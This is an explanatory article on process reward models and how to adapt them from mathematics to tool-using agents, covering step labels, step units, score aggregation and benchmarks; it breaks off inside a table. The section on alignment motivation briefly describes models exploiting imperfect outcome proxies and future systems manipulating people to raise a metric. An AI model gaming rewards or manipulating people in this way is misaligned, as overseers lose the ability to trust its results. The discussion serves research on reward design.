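# Process reward models for tool-using agents: why short steps and binary labels fall short, and what to score instead

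## Process reward models and tool-using agents

A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of a piece of work, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished piece. In practice, both are language models, and so is the model that produced the work. The work might be a mathematical solution written out line by line, or the record of what an agent did. An agent here is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and runs code to find an answer.

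Researchers built most process reward models (PRMs) for mathematics. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes PRMs for agents as largely underexplored, and some researchers argue that PRMs modelled on the mathematical ones are unfit for agents.

### One solution, scored both ways

A class of 30 students sits a test. Twenty score 80, eight score 90 and two score 100. What is the mean? The correct answer is 84. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, print a solution in which a version of GPT-4 went wrong while trying to save itself some multiplication. Cut down to four lines, it runs like this:

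| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scores add up to 20 × 80 + 8 × 90 + 2 × 100. | | correct |
| 2. That equals 80 × 21 + 8 × 90 + 100. | | incorrect |
| 3. The sum is 2,500. | | none |
| 4. The mean is 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33. | incorrect | none |

The first mistake is in step 2, which changes one of the two scores of 100 to 80. An ORM learns from a single label for the whole solution, which a program can assign by checking the final answer against the answer key. A PRM learns from a label on each step. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, so steps 3 and 4 have no label, although their arithmetic is correct given the earlier steps. In the earlier paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, because their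 label recorded whether the steps so far were correct.

Suppose the model had made a second mistake and written 2,500 ÷ 30 = 84. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer matches the key and the outcome label changes to correct, but the process label on step 2 stays the same.

A trained PRM usually returns the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, researchers combine these probabilities into one score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while other researchers take the lowest. If a solution's four steps scored 0.95, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, the product would be about 0.03 and the minimum 0.10, so one bad step gives the solution a low score under either method. The product also slightly penalizes long solutions.

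### Where the step labels come from

The first source of step labels is people. For PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, human labellers judged each step in solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check. The training set holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers knew the final answer but had no reference solution, so that they wouldn't be tied to one method. Most of the solutions they saw were rated highly by the current PRM but ended in a wrong answer, which meant the PRM had misjudged at least one step.

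The resulting PRM, choosing among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 candidates each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The ORM and the PRM had learned from different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of the labellers to supply the labels. Process supervision gave better results at every data size.

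Labels on that scale are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with rollouts. A rollout is one run of a model from a given point to a final answer. They took each step of a solution, had a language model finish the problem eight times from there, and checked the eight answers against the key. Two labels can come out of this:

- The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
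- The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach it, which is the success rate after the step.

Wang and colleagues trained on the hard label mainly for convenience, because it let them use an ordinary language-modelling set-up with a special token for each of the two verdicts.

The hard rule is lenient because a single successful rollout is enough to label a step good. Suppose a model continuing from step 2 of the class problem notices the slip and recovers one time in ten. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the rule would label a plain mistake as good more often than not. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, found many incorrect steps from which some rollouts succeeded. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, add that the rule ignores whether a step raises or lowers the success rate, so a step that raises it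 from 10% to 50% gets the same label as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. With one small model, the hard rule labelled 70.2% of their steps as correct, and an evaluator could do well in training by approving nearly everything until they balanced the two classes.

Newer rules compare success rates before and after the step, but the resulting label is often still binary. *GenPRM* labels a step good if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar threshold to reasoning about software tests. A manual check of 450 of its step labels led to 46 corrections, which gives a rough idea of how noisy such labels can be.

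### Evaluators that write before they judge

The early PRMs gave only a verdict. A generative PRM first writes out its reasoning about the step, and *GenPRM* also writes code. Given step 2 above, it would write a short analysis, then a few lines of Python to compute both sides of the claimed equality. A separate program would run the code and return 2,520 and 2,500. With that output in its context, the model predicts "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the step's score. Because the written reasoning varies between attempts, one can also sample several attempts and average the scores.

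Zhao and colleagues measured this on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. They used the F1 score, which rewards catching errors and penalises false alarms. A model with 7 billion parameters that answered Yes or No directly scored 60.0. *GenPRM*, at the same size and with the same 23,000 training examples, scored 75.2, and 80.5 with eight attempts per step. A conventional PRM ten times as large scored 78.3. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, since a version trained without any code, also with eight attempts, reached 78.8. *GenPRM* needs more computation to judge each step than a model that answers directly.

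### What people use the scores for

One use is best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. This doesn't change the model that produces the candidates. In *Math-Shepherd*, using a PRM to pick the best of 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model gave 47.0% on the 500 MATH problems, against 45.3% with an ORM. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at 93.3% against 92.6%. With an agent, the candidates can be possible next steps instead of complete solutions.

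The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the scores serve as rewards and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of every step instead of only at the end of the solution. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came from an ORM. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common algorithm for such training. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

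### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, had a reason besides accuracy to favour process supervision. When people label the steps, a model is rewarded for reasoning that a person has read and endorsed, whereas outcome supervision rewards the answer however the model reached it. Lightman and colleagues describe outcomes as an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, which a model may learn to exploit. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind considered future systems that might raise a metric by subtly manipulating people, and hoped this would be easier to detect if people could follow the systems' reasoning.

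Their own experiment on GSM8K gives the idea some support. Training on final answers and training on reasoning steps led to similar rates of wrong answers. But among solutions with the right answer, human raters found at least one faulty step in 12.4% for the best model that used reinforcement learning directly on final answers, and in 3.8% for the best process-based one. The raters often disagreed, though, and the ranges around the two figures overlap. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on outcome labels agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels themselves. Reinforcement learning against such a model lowered the share of right-answer solutions with a faulty step to 5.5%, so part of the benefit didn't require step labels.

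Lightman and colleagues found that the safer method, process supervision, was also more accurate, which removes the usual reason for not adopting it. They did not know how far this would hold outside mathematics.

Labeling steps with rollouts instead of human judgments weakens the case. *Math-Shepherd* counts a step as good if it can lead to the right answer, without any person endorsing it. A PRM trained this way still scores steps, but it learns from outcomes, so it would give a high score to a strange or unreadable step that reliably leads to the right answer.

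### From a line of arithmetic to a tool call

Agents commonly work in a format that comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. The model writes some reasoning, then a call to a tool, then receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. It repeats this until it gives an answer. One of their examples asks how high the land is in the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. The second round of that example stands here beside the first step of the class problem:

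| | Mathematical step | Agent step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The scores add up to 20 × 80 + 8 × 90 + 2 × 100. | The page on the orogeny does not mention the eastern sector, so look for that phrase. |
| Tool call | none | Lookup[eastern sector] |
| Observation that follows | none | A sentence placing the eastern sector in the High Plains. |

Anyone with the problem and the earlier lines can check the mathematical step completely. But whether the agent's lookup was worth making depends on what the page contains, which the agent could not know when it made the call. This lookup was useful, but the next search, for "High Plains", led to a page explaining that the name covers two separate regions, and the agent had to search again.

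Tool use introduces a kind of failure that written-out mathematics does not have. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed question-answering trajectories (a trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, calls and observations on one task). Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of the failures, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23%. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces most tool-use errors to the agent's dealings with its environment, such as misreading a tool's output, rather than to mistakes in logic or calculation.

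Labelling is also harder for tool-using agents. A model can restart a mathematical solution from step 2 as many times as needed. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't go back and try again after sending an email or deleting a file, so repeated rollouts from that point are impossible without a copy of the environment. This is less of an obstacle for agents that only read web pages.

### The argument in four premises

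The case against using mathematical PRMs for agents has its clearest statement in a paper from November 2025. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, present an evaluator of their own for agents that look for information, and explain in the introduction why they think existing ones fall short. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Existing PRMs judge short pieces of reasoning, typically one or two sentences, in isolation, and return a binary verdict on their validity.
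2. An agent step joins reasoning to a tool call, such as a web search or a code run, and an evaluator has to judge the two together.
3. The quality of such a step depends on several factors, among them how well the agent interpreted the last tool output, how informative the new call is, and what it plans to do next.
4. A binary verdict is too coarse to carry those factors.

If all four hold, an evaluator for agents has to judge larger steps and give finer scores. Lee and colleagues raise a separate difficulty, which is that an agent's record becomes very long after many tool calls.

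The second premise comes close to describing how *ReAct* agents work, but the first needs correcting. Its claim about step length fits PRM800K, where a step was one line of a solution and could be as short as "So 5x = 6x - 14." It fits less well with *StepWiser* and *GenPRM*, the two systems that Lee and colleagues cite for it. In *StepWiser*, Xiong and colleagues had their model divide its reasoning into chunks with a single purpose each, which can run to several lines of text and equations. In *GenPRM*, Zhao and colleagues had the solver number its steps because splitting at line breaks made them too short.

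Process reward models give a verdict on one short step at a time, but they usually have more than that step as input. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes the usual input as the problem together with the solution up to and including the step. *StepWiser* and *GenPRM* both work this way.

PRM800K's labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, so the labels were not always binary either. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also made progress towards the solution. The largest early dataset therefore already separated correctness from progress. Lightman and colleagues allowed the neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. In the first phase of labelling, when labellers built solutions step by step from the model's suggestions, they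 often got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which were reasonable but didn't help much.

The distinction then largely dropped out because it seemed to make little difference. Lightman and colleagues' PRM solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems when they counted neutral steps as positive and 77.4% when they counted them as negative, a difference of four problems. Wang and colleagues also saw little difference between two classes and three, and settled on two. Some later work still uses three labels, such as the labelling prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025), which has good, OK and bad, with "OK" covering steps that are correct but redundant or only partly useful. But two labels remain common. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, the PRM learns to produce one of two words for each step.

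It is fairer to say that most PRMs learn from short steps with two labels, and that using two labels was a choice made after a third seemed to add little in mathematics. The evidence for that choice came from picking among complete solutions, where a few idle lines do no harm as long as the answer is right. When an agent is choosing its next search, however, an idle step uses up a tool call and perhaps part of a limited budget.

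The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. A binary verdict can rest on many factors, as when a driving examiner weighs dozens of things and returns a pass or a fail. The verdict doesn't show which factor decided it, or which of two passes was the better drive. For many PRMs, even that loss is smaller than it looks, because they give graded scores despite using binary labels. *GenPRM*'s score is the probability of a "Yes", so it can be used to rank two steps that both deserve a "Yes", but it is less clear what such a ranking measures. A model trained to recognise mistakes may give its highest scores to the steps it rates least likely to contain one, and for an agent those could easily be the steps that attempt the least.

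## What counts as one step

Scoring the steps of a trajectory requires deciding where each step begins and ends. The formal definition of a PRM in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) leaves that decision open. It covers any function that divides a trajectory into consecutive spans of text and gives each span a number. An ORM is then the special case in which a single span covers the whole trajectory. There are at least five sensible ways to divide an agent's work, and they reveal different mistakes.

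### One search task, cut five ways

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data-labelling company Scale AI, includes an annotated attempt to calculate Japan's population in ten years from its 2023 population, birth rate and death rate, assuming no migration. A language model worked one agent step at a time. A human annotator marked the three parts of each step (the thought, the tool name and the arguments) as correct or incorrect and rewrote whatever was wrong. The model then continued from the corrected version.

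The model began with a single Google search for the growth rate, birth rate, death rate and population. The annotator accepted the thought and the choice of tool but replaced the query with a simpler one for the birth rate. This returned a Wikipedia extract that gave both the birth rate and the death rate, 6.6 and 11.7 per 1,000 people. The model's next thought repeated its first, and it searched for the death rate, which it already had. The annotator replaced this with a search for the population, which was 124.62 million. In its third step, the model projected the population in Python but entered a growth rate of +0.0012, so the projected population rose to about 125.9 million. The correct rate was (6.6 − 11.7) ÷ 1,000 = −0.0051, which gives about 118.4 million.

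The unit determines which piece of work the score is for, not how much of the trajectory the evaluator can read:

| Unit | What gets a score | A mistake it can expose here |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | One sentence of reasoning | The second thought repeats the first, although both rates are now known. |
| Part of an agent step | The thought, the tool name or the arguments | The code contains the wrong growth rate, while the thought and the tool are fine. |
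| Whole agent step | The thought and the tool call together | The thought announces a projection from Japan's growth rate, but the code uses a rate that matches neither search result. |
| Whole step with its observation | The same, plus what the tool returned | The projected population rises in a country where deaths outnumber births. |
| Segment | All the steps that serve one sub-goal | The model's original plan put the calculation before the searches that would supply its figures. |

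An evaluator that scored only the written reasoning, as many mathematical PRMs do, would approve the third step, because the thought is correct and the mistake is in the code. This kind of mistake is also hard to spot. When Nath and colleagues asked 16 language models to choose between a faulty step and its correction, the models often failed on pairs that differed only in the arguments.

Scoring a whole step catches such a mistake but doesn't show where it is. In the last step of the Japan task, the model gave the right answer but broke the required format by writing it with commas, as 118,408,275. A single label for the step would treat this the same as the wrong growth rate. Labeling each part of the step would at least show that both mistakes were in the arguments.

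### Before the tool runs, or after

An evaluator can score a tool call before the tool runs. If the score is low, the system can discard the call and generate another. Once the tool has run, the evaluator has better evidence, but it is too late to prevent the call.

The extra evidence helps an evaluator judge the model's search for the death rate, which returned a World Bank page whose extract contained no figure. From the query alone, the evaluator could tell that the search was unnecessary, but not that it would also fail to return the rate.

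If steps are scored only after the observation, a system choosing an agent's next step has to run every option before it can compare them. That may be acceptable for four searches, but not for sending four versions of an email to see which gets the best reply. Scoring after the observation also mixes the quality of a decision with luck, since a sensible query can return nothing because no page has the answer.

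Some evaluators score even earlier, while the model is still writing the call. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores the choice of function (another word for a tool) and then each argument as the model fills it in. At each point the model generates several continuations, and the system keeps the ones that score highest. Lin and colleagues found that it helps to generate many continuations and keep few of them. The calls are in JSON, a structured text format, and the model can't correct a wrong function name or argument by writing more, so any computation spent extending a faulty candidate is wasted.

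On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models write correct calls, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 82.8% to 85.6%. Generating complete calls and using an ORM to pick the best gave 83.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was smaller, from 88.7% to 89.5%, and picking with an ORM lowered the score to 87.4%. The two methods also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer scores.

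### The ToolComp experiment

Nath and colleagues compared four of these options. Their benchmark, ToolComp, has 485 tasks that require a chain of tool calls. It includes human-verified final answers and 1,731 step labels. In 287 tasks, a model may use eleven tools, including weather data, stock prices and a calculator. The other 198 allow only Google Search and Python. About 85% of the tasks need at least three tool calls, and a fifth need seven or more.

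The best of the 16 models tested, none newer than 2024, was OpenAI's o1-preview. It answered 61.8% of the tasks correctly and scored 80.2% at telling a corrected step from a faulty one, with ties counting as half. The two scores were moderately correlated across the models (0.63), so the step labels seem to measure something that matters for the answer without duplicating it.

To train PRMs, Nath and colleagues generated a separate set of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, attempted them, and GPT-4o labelled and corrected the steps in place of the annotator. This produced 14,932 pairs, each containing a faulty step and its correction. The PRMs, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to score the corrections high and the faulty steps low. Two versions gave each agent step a single score, and two scored its parts separately. Only one version of each kind included the observation.

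For the test, Nath and colleagues first trained another copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the corrected trajectories and had it attempt every ToolComp task 50 times. The PRM then ranked 30 of those attempts, drawn at random, and the top-ranked one counted as its choice. Averaged over 500 draws, the choice had the right answer this often:

| | With the observation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One score per agent step | 60.25% | 55.43% |
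| One score per part | 49.48% | 45.70% |

Scoring whole steps instead of parts added about ten points, and including the observation added four or five. The best version came close to the ceiling, the share of tasks where at least one of the 30 attempts was right.

The observation may help less than the results suggest. GPT-4o was given the tool's output when it labelled a step, so the versions without the observation had to predict labels that depended partly on information they lacked. The test also used finished attempts, in which every tool had already run. An evaluator that helps an agent choose its next search would have no output to read, so the fair comparison for that job is between 55.43% and 45.70%.

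### Why did finer scores do worse?

Nath and colleagues suggest that labels on parts of a step are noisy and too detailed. They argue that a single label per step leaves the PRM freer to learn what makes one step better than another.

The noise is plausible given their instructions to GPT-4o, which were to be lenient, to accept a thought if it was roughly reasonable and the tool call matched it, and to accept any reasonable choice of tool. A thought that led the agent slightly astray would therefore often count as correct, even when the step as a whole was wrong.

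If noise is the problem, finer scores should do better when the labels are exact. That is roughly what Lin and colleagues found. They had the correct calls on file, so a program could label every function name and argument by checking for an exact match. They then trained three evaluators on the same data with different amounts of detail and measured how often each was right about a complete response:

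| Labels used in training | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The whole response only (an ORM) | 98.39% | 1.61% |
| All labels except those on individual arguments | 99.06% | 0.94% |
| All labels | 99.38% | 0.62% |

The accuracies are close together because the task is easy, and approving every response would have been right 79% of the time. But the most detailed labels cut the errors by more than half, so finer labels are evidently not harmful in themselves. It is less certain that clean labels would have made finer labels work in ToolComp, because *ToolPRM* also had far more training data, about five million step labels, and its evaluators never had to follow an agent through a series of results.

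The difference may also come purely from arithmetic. The 60.25% comes from ranking each trajectory by its single highest step score. If Nath and colleagues ranked trajectories the same way with the other versions, scoring the parts of each step gave every bad trajectory three or four times as many chances to get a misleadingly high score. Suppose a bad trajectory has five steps and each score independently has a 5% chance of being misleadingly high. The chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, with one score per step, and rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with four. Nath and colleagues compared ways of combining scores only for the version that scores whole steps with their observations, so their results can't show how much this mattered.

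### Turning step scores into one score

For that version, how the scores were combined made a very large difference. The table shows the results alongside two invented trajectories. In one, an agent runs a useless search, tries again and reaches the right answer, with step scores of 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. In the other, an agent takes four mediocre steps to a wrong answer, with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

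| Method | Recovers, right answer | Mediocre, wrong answer | Accuracy on ToolComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60.25% |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.58 | 25.74% |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 23.68% |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.11 | 23.06% |

Only the maximum gives a higher score to the agent that got the answer right. The minimum scores a trajectory by its worst step, so an agent that makes one bad call and recovers still gets that call's low score. The average reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. The product also gives higher scores to short trajectories, as it does to short solutions in mathematics.

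Mathematicians had good reason to use the minimum and the product. In the class problem, changing a score of 100 to 80 makes every later line wrong, and the solution fails unless someone goes back and corrects the error. But an agent that runs a useless search still has everything it found earlier, and its next search may succeed. Errors within a single tool call are more like those in mathematics, because a wrong argument stays wrong.

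The choice of method also determines whether process supervision beats outcome supervision. The ORM was right on about 49% of the tasks with the same set of attempts. Nath and colleagues report that their PRM beat it by 11 points, but with any of the other three methods the PRM would have scored more than 20 points below the ORM.

Taking the maximum ignores every step except the highest-scoring one, so an agent could delete the wrong file in its second step without lowering its score, as long as some other step scored well. Nath and colleagues also found that the highest score tended to fall on a late step. They count this in the method's favour because late steps are a better sign of success. But the last step delivers the final answer, so an evaluator that scores it with the whole history in view works much like an ORM.

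That can't be the whole explanation, because the ORM should then have done just as well, and it didn't. The gap may come from the training data. Each of the PRM's training pairs contrasts two versions of one step after the same history, whereas the ORM learned from pairs of whole trajectories that could differ in many places. Ranking the attempts by the score of their last step alone would be a good test, but none of the four methods did this.

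Mathematical PRMs can also shift towards judging outcomes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examined which step received the lowest score from each of several openly available PRMs. For some of them it was often the final step, which usually contains the answer, so ranking solutions by their lowest step score largely meant ranking them by their answers. The paper recommends also testing whether a PRM can locate a mistake, because success at best-of-n selection doesn't show that it judges the process.

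### Longer steps and sub-goals

Agent steps at least have clear boundaries, because each ends with a tool call, whereas ordinary written reasoning has no such markers. DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), this was partly because a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning and partly because it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

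*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a first version of the model with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a model can improve a great deal without anyone defining a step, but not whether good step scores would have helped further.

In *StepWiser*, Xiong and colleagues tried to define what counts as a step. They found that the usual method, splitting the text at blank lines, often separated a sentence from the equation it introduced. One resulting "step" read, in full, "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which contains nothing to judge. Their rules required each chunk to have a single purpose and follow an unbroken line of reasoning, with a new chunk starting when the work entered a new phase, such as checking the answer.

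Xiong and colleagues had a large model divide correct solutions according to these rules, then trained smaller models on the results so that they marked the chunks themselves while solving a problem. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0, with no loss of accuracy. Labelling also took less compute, because each step needs its own set of rollouts and the number of steps to label fell from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million.

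Whether chunks produced better evaluators depended on the training. Xiong and colleagues tested evaluators on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, and used two rules for deriving labels from rollouts. Evaluators that learned from labelled examples to give only a verdict scored about the same with blank-line steps as with chunks (27.5 and 27.2 under one rule, 23.9 and 24.1 under the other). Evaluators that wrote out their reasoning and were trained by reinforcement learning improved with chunks, from 32.4 to 36.1 and from 31.0 to 36.2. Xiong and colleagues think that steps with little content harm reinforcement learning more. These evaluators were all small and judged only mathematics, but the method could be useful for agents that reason at length between tool calls. In open models that think at length before answering, splitting at blank lines produced more than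 150 steps of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

Agents can have the opposite problem, where a single sub-goal takes several tool calls. *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups agent steps into segments. In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent has to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge. It takes seven steps, which GPT-4o sorts into four segments: working out the task, taking the bowl from the fridge, cleaning it at the sink, and putting it back. Opening the fridge achieves little by itself, but it makes sense as part of fetching the bowl.

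A reward model then scores each segment. It learns from whole trajectories, without segment labels, by minimizing (R − (r₁ + … + rₙ))², where R is the outcome and r₁ to rₙ are the segment scores. This pushes the scores to add up to R but does little to determine how R is divided among the segments. In practice, 66.3% of the reward went to the later part of the trajectory, so the scores favored the steps closest to the result, as with the maximum in ToolComp.

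Lu and colleagues correct for this with what they call hindsight. They train a second model to predict an action removed from a finished trajectory, using everything before and after it. Then they divide the probability this model gives the action by the probability the agent gave it using only what came before. A ratio above 1 means that the action looks like a better choice once the rest of the trajectory is known. They add up the ratios in each segment, multiply the segment's score by the total, and rescale the results. In the bowl task, this raised the reward for fetching the bowl from 0.118 to 0.205 and lowered the reward for the last segment from 0.681 to 0.589.

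Using these rewards in reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues' agent scored 83.6 on ALFWorld, against 79.1 for the best method that rewards individual agent steps. On VirtualHome, another household simulation, it scored 59.1 against 53.4. They also removed the two components in turn:

| | ALFWorld | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| Segments only | 80.6 | 55.1 |
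| Hindsight only | 82.1 | 57.9 |
| Both | 83.6 | 59.1 |

Segments helped each time, but by only one or two points, and hindsight contributed more. GPT-4o draws the segment boundaries after the trajectory is finished, so the method suits training but can't help an agent choose its next call. In failed trajectories, GPT-4o often put several attempts at the same sub-goal into one segment, which hides the difference between a sensible attempt and a careless one.

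How much segments matter depends on the task. In ALFWorld, more than half of the segments contained at least two agent steps. But in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent looks for products, GPT-4o classified 89.3% of trajectories as needing no grouping, and Lu and colleagues went back to scoring single steps. The WebShop gain from 64.1 to 69.1 therefore did not come from segments. The Japan task is in between, since the searches for the two rates and the population serve one sub-goal, while the calculation is a single step with its own purpose.

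## Why correct and incorrect do not cover every agent step

Many agent steps can't be labeled correct or incorrect because they don't contain a claim. A search query is a question and a delete command is an order, so neither can be true or false. Binary labels suit mathematics better, because a line of mathematics usually states a claim that a reader can check against the lines above it.

### What correct means in mathematics

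*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers judge reasoning, calls this property validity. A valid step contains no errors. For factual questions, researchers commonly take this to mean that the step follows from the earlier ones, or at least doesn't contradict them. For mathematics, it means accurate calculation and sound inference. The survey distinguishes validity from utility, which is whether a step helps to reach the right answer. In the class problem, the remark that 30 is an even number would be valid but have no utility.

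People don't always agree on whether a step is valid, even in mathematics. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count a step as wrong if it contains a faulty calculation, an unsound deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing condition or justification. They gave annotators with doctoral-level training a reference solution and asked them to find the first error in a model's solution. They kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

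Steps are also harder to label as valid or invalid after the first error. If a line gives x = 2 when x is 3, the next lines may do correct algebra with the wrong number. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake, leaving later steps unlabeled, and Zheng and colleagues ask only for the location of that mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test based on recent mathematical olympiads, counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong, as in a competition. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a separate category, the accumulation error, for a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise.

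### Five steps that test the definition

The reasoning in an agent step can be valid or invalid, as in mathematics. The tool call and its result are harder to label as correct or incorrect.

Suppose an agent opens a page at a valid address and the server returns a 404 error, meaning it can't find the page. The agent did nothing wrong, but it got no closer to an answer. Labelling the step correct would reward the agent despite the lack of progress, and labelling it incorrect would punish a reasonable attempt.

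Repeating a search with the same wording is sensible if the first attempt timed out, but wasteful if the agent already has the results. *LAMB* (2026) defines an action as redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and meets no precondition for a later step. Retrying a failed action without addressing the cause is therefore redundant, whereas looking again after the environment has changed often isn't.

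A sensible search can also find nothing. In a task from ALFWorld, the household simulation, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table and first looks in two drawers that don't hold the knife. *TrajEvolve* (2026) replays the trajectory without those visits, finds that the agent can still complete the task, and labels the visits redundant. *LAMB*, which also uses ALFWorld, would not label them redundant, because it judges an action only by what the agent could have known beforehand, and the agent didn't know where the knife was.

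Suppose an agent answers the question about Japan's future population with 118.4 million without running a search. The answer matches the key, so an outcome label would be positive. In mathematics, the missing justification would make this an error. For an agent, whether skipping the search is an error depends on the task. The model may remember the fact from training, but a missing search matters more when the user needs evidence.

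An agent may delete the current draft when it should delete an old one. The function exists, the argument has the right format, and the tool returns a success message. An evaluator can find the mistake only by comparing the call with what the user wanted.

### The labels in AgentProcessBench

Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench, presented at the KDD conference in 2026, to test how well language models judge steps like these. They used three labels:

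| Label | Meaning | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct and effective | A correct tool call or reading of its output; information that narrows the task down; the correction of an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Neutral or exploratory | An unavoidable outside failure, such as a 404 error; a restatement or partial plan that adds nothing; a step with no clear benefit or harm |
| −1 | Incorrect or harmful | Misread output or invented evidence; a broken policy; a failed action repeated without a real change; a false claim that leads the agent astray |

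A step gets +1 only if it is both correct and useful. This resembles the positive label in PRM800K, but the neutral label here also covers failures with external causes.

The benchmark has 200 tasks, drawn equally from four existing collections. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA tasks require longer research on the web and in files. The tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) involve several rounds of tool calls. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves customers and has to follow a company's rules. Five models attempted every task: two versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Human annotators labelled 8,509 steps in the resulting 1,000 trajectories.

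Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. It equals (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c is about 53%, so the annotators achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

The annotators had seen labels suggested by three language models, which could have pushed them towards the same answers. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without these suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of the steps. The final labels also matched each model's labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the annotators were evidently not just copying. Agreement on neutral steps is less certain, because the two annotators disagreed on 10.9% of all steps and only about 5% are neutral, by a rough calculation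 from the published shares. They could have disagreed about most of the neutral steps and still reached 89.1% overall agreement.

### When a mistake spoils later steps

Fan and colleagues also use an error-propagation rule, which gives −1 to every step that depends on an earlier mistake until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a subtask that doesn't depend on it.

Suppose the agent in the Japan task misreads the death rate as 1.17 per 1,000 instead of 11.7. That step earns −1. If the agent then looks up the current population, that search can still earn +1 because it doesn't use the death rate. The projection does use it, so it earns −1 even if the code is otherwise correct. If the agent goes back to the page and corrects the rate, the correction earns +1, and the projection can then be scored without a penalty for the earlier error.

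This rule is stricter than judging each step in isolation but more forgiving than treating everything after the first error as wrong. It also keeps the agent from getting credit for competent work based on a false premise. But the evaluator must determine which steps depend on which, and wrongly marking one step as an error can cause it to mismark the rest of the trajectory. The rule works best for reversible mistakes. After deleting the wrong file, for example, an agent can move on to an unrelated subtask and earn +1 again while the file is still missing.

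### Good steps in failed attempts

The simplest way to label steps is to copy the outcome to each of them. Reinforcement learning with GRPO and a reward for the final answer does something similar, since every step in a trajectory gets the same credit. The human labels show how often this would be wrong:

| | Correct steps in failed trajectories | Incorrect steps in successful ones | Neutral steps, failed / successful |
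|---|---|---|---|
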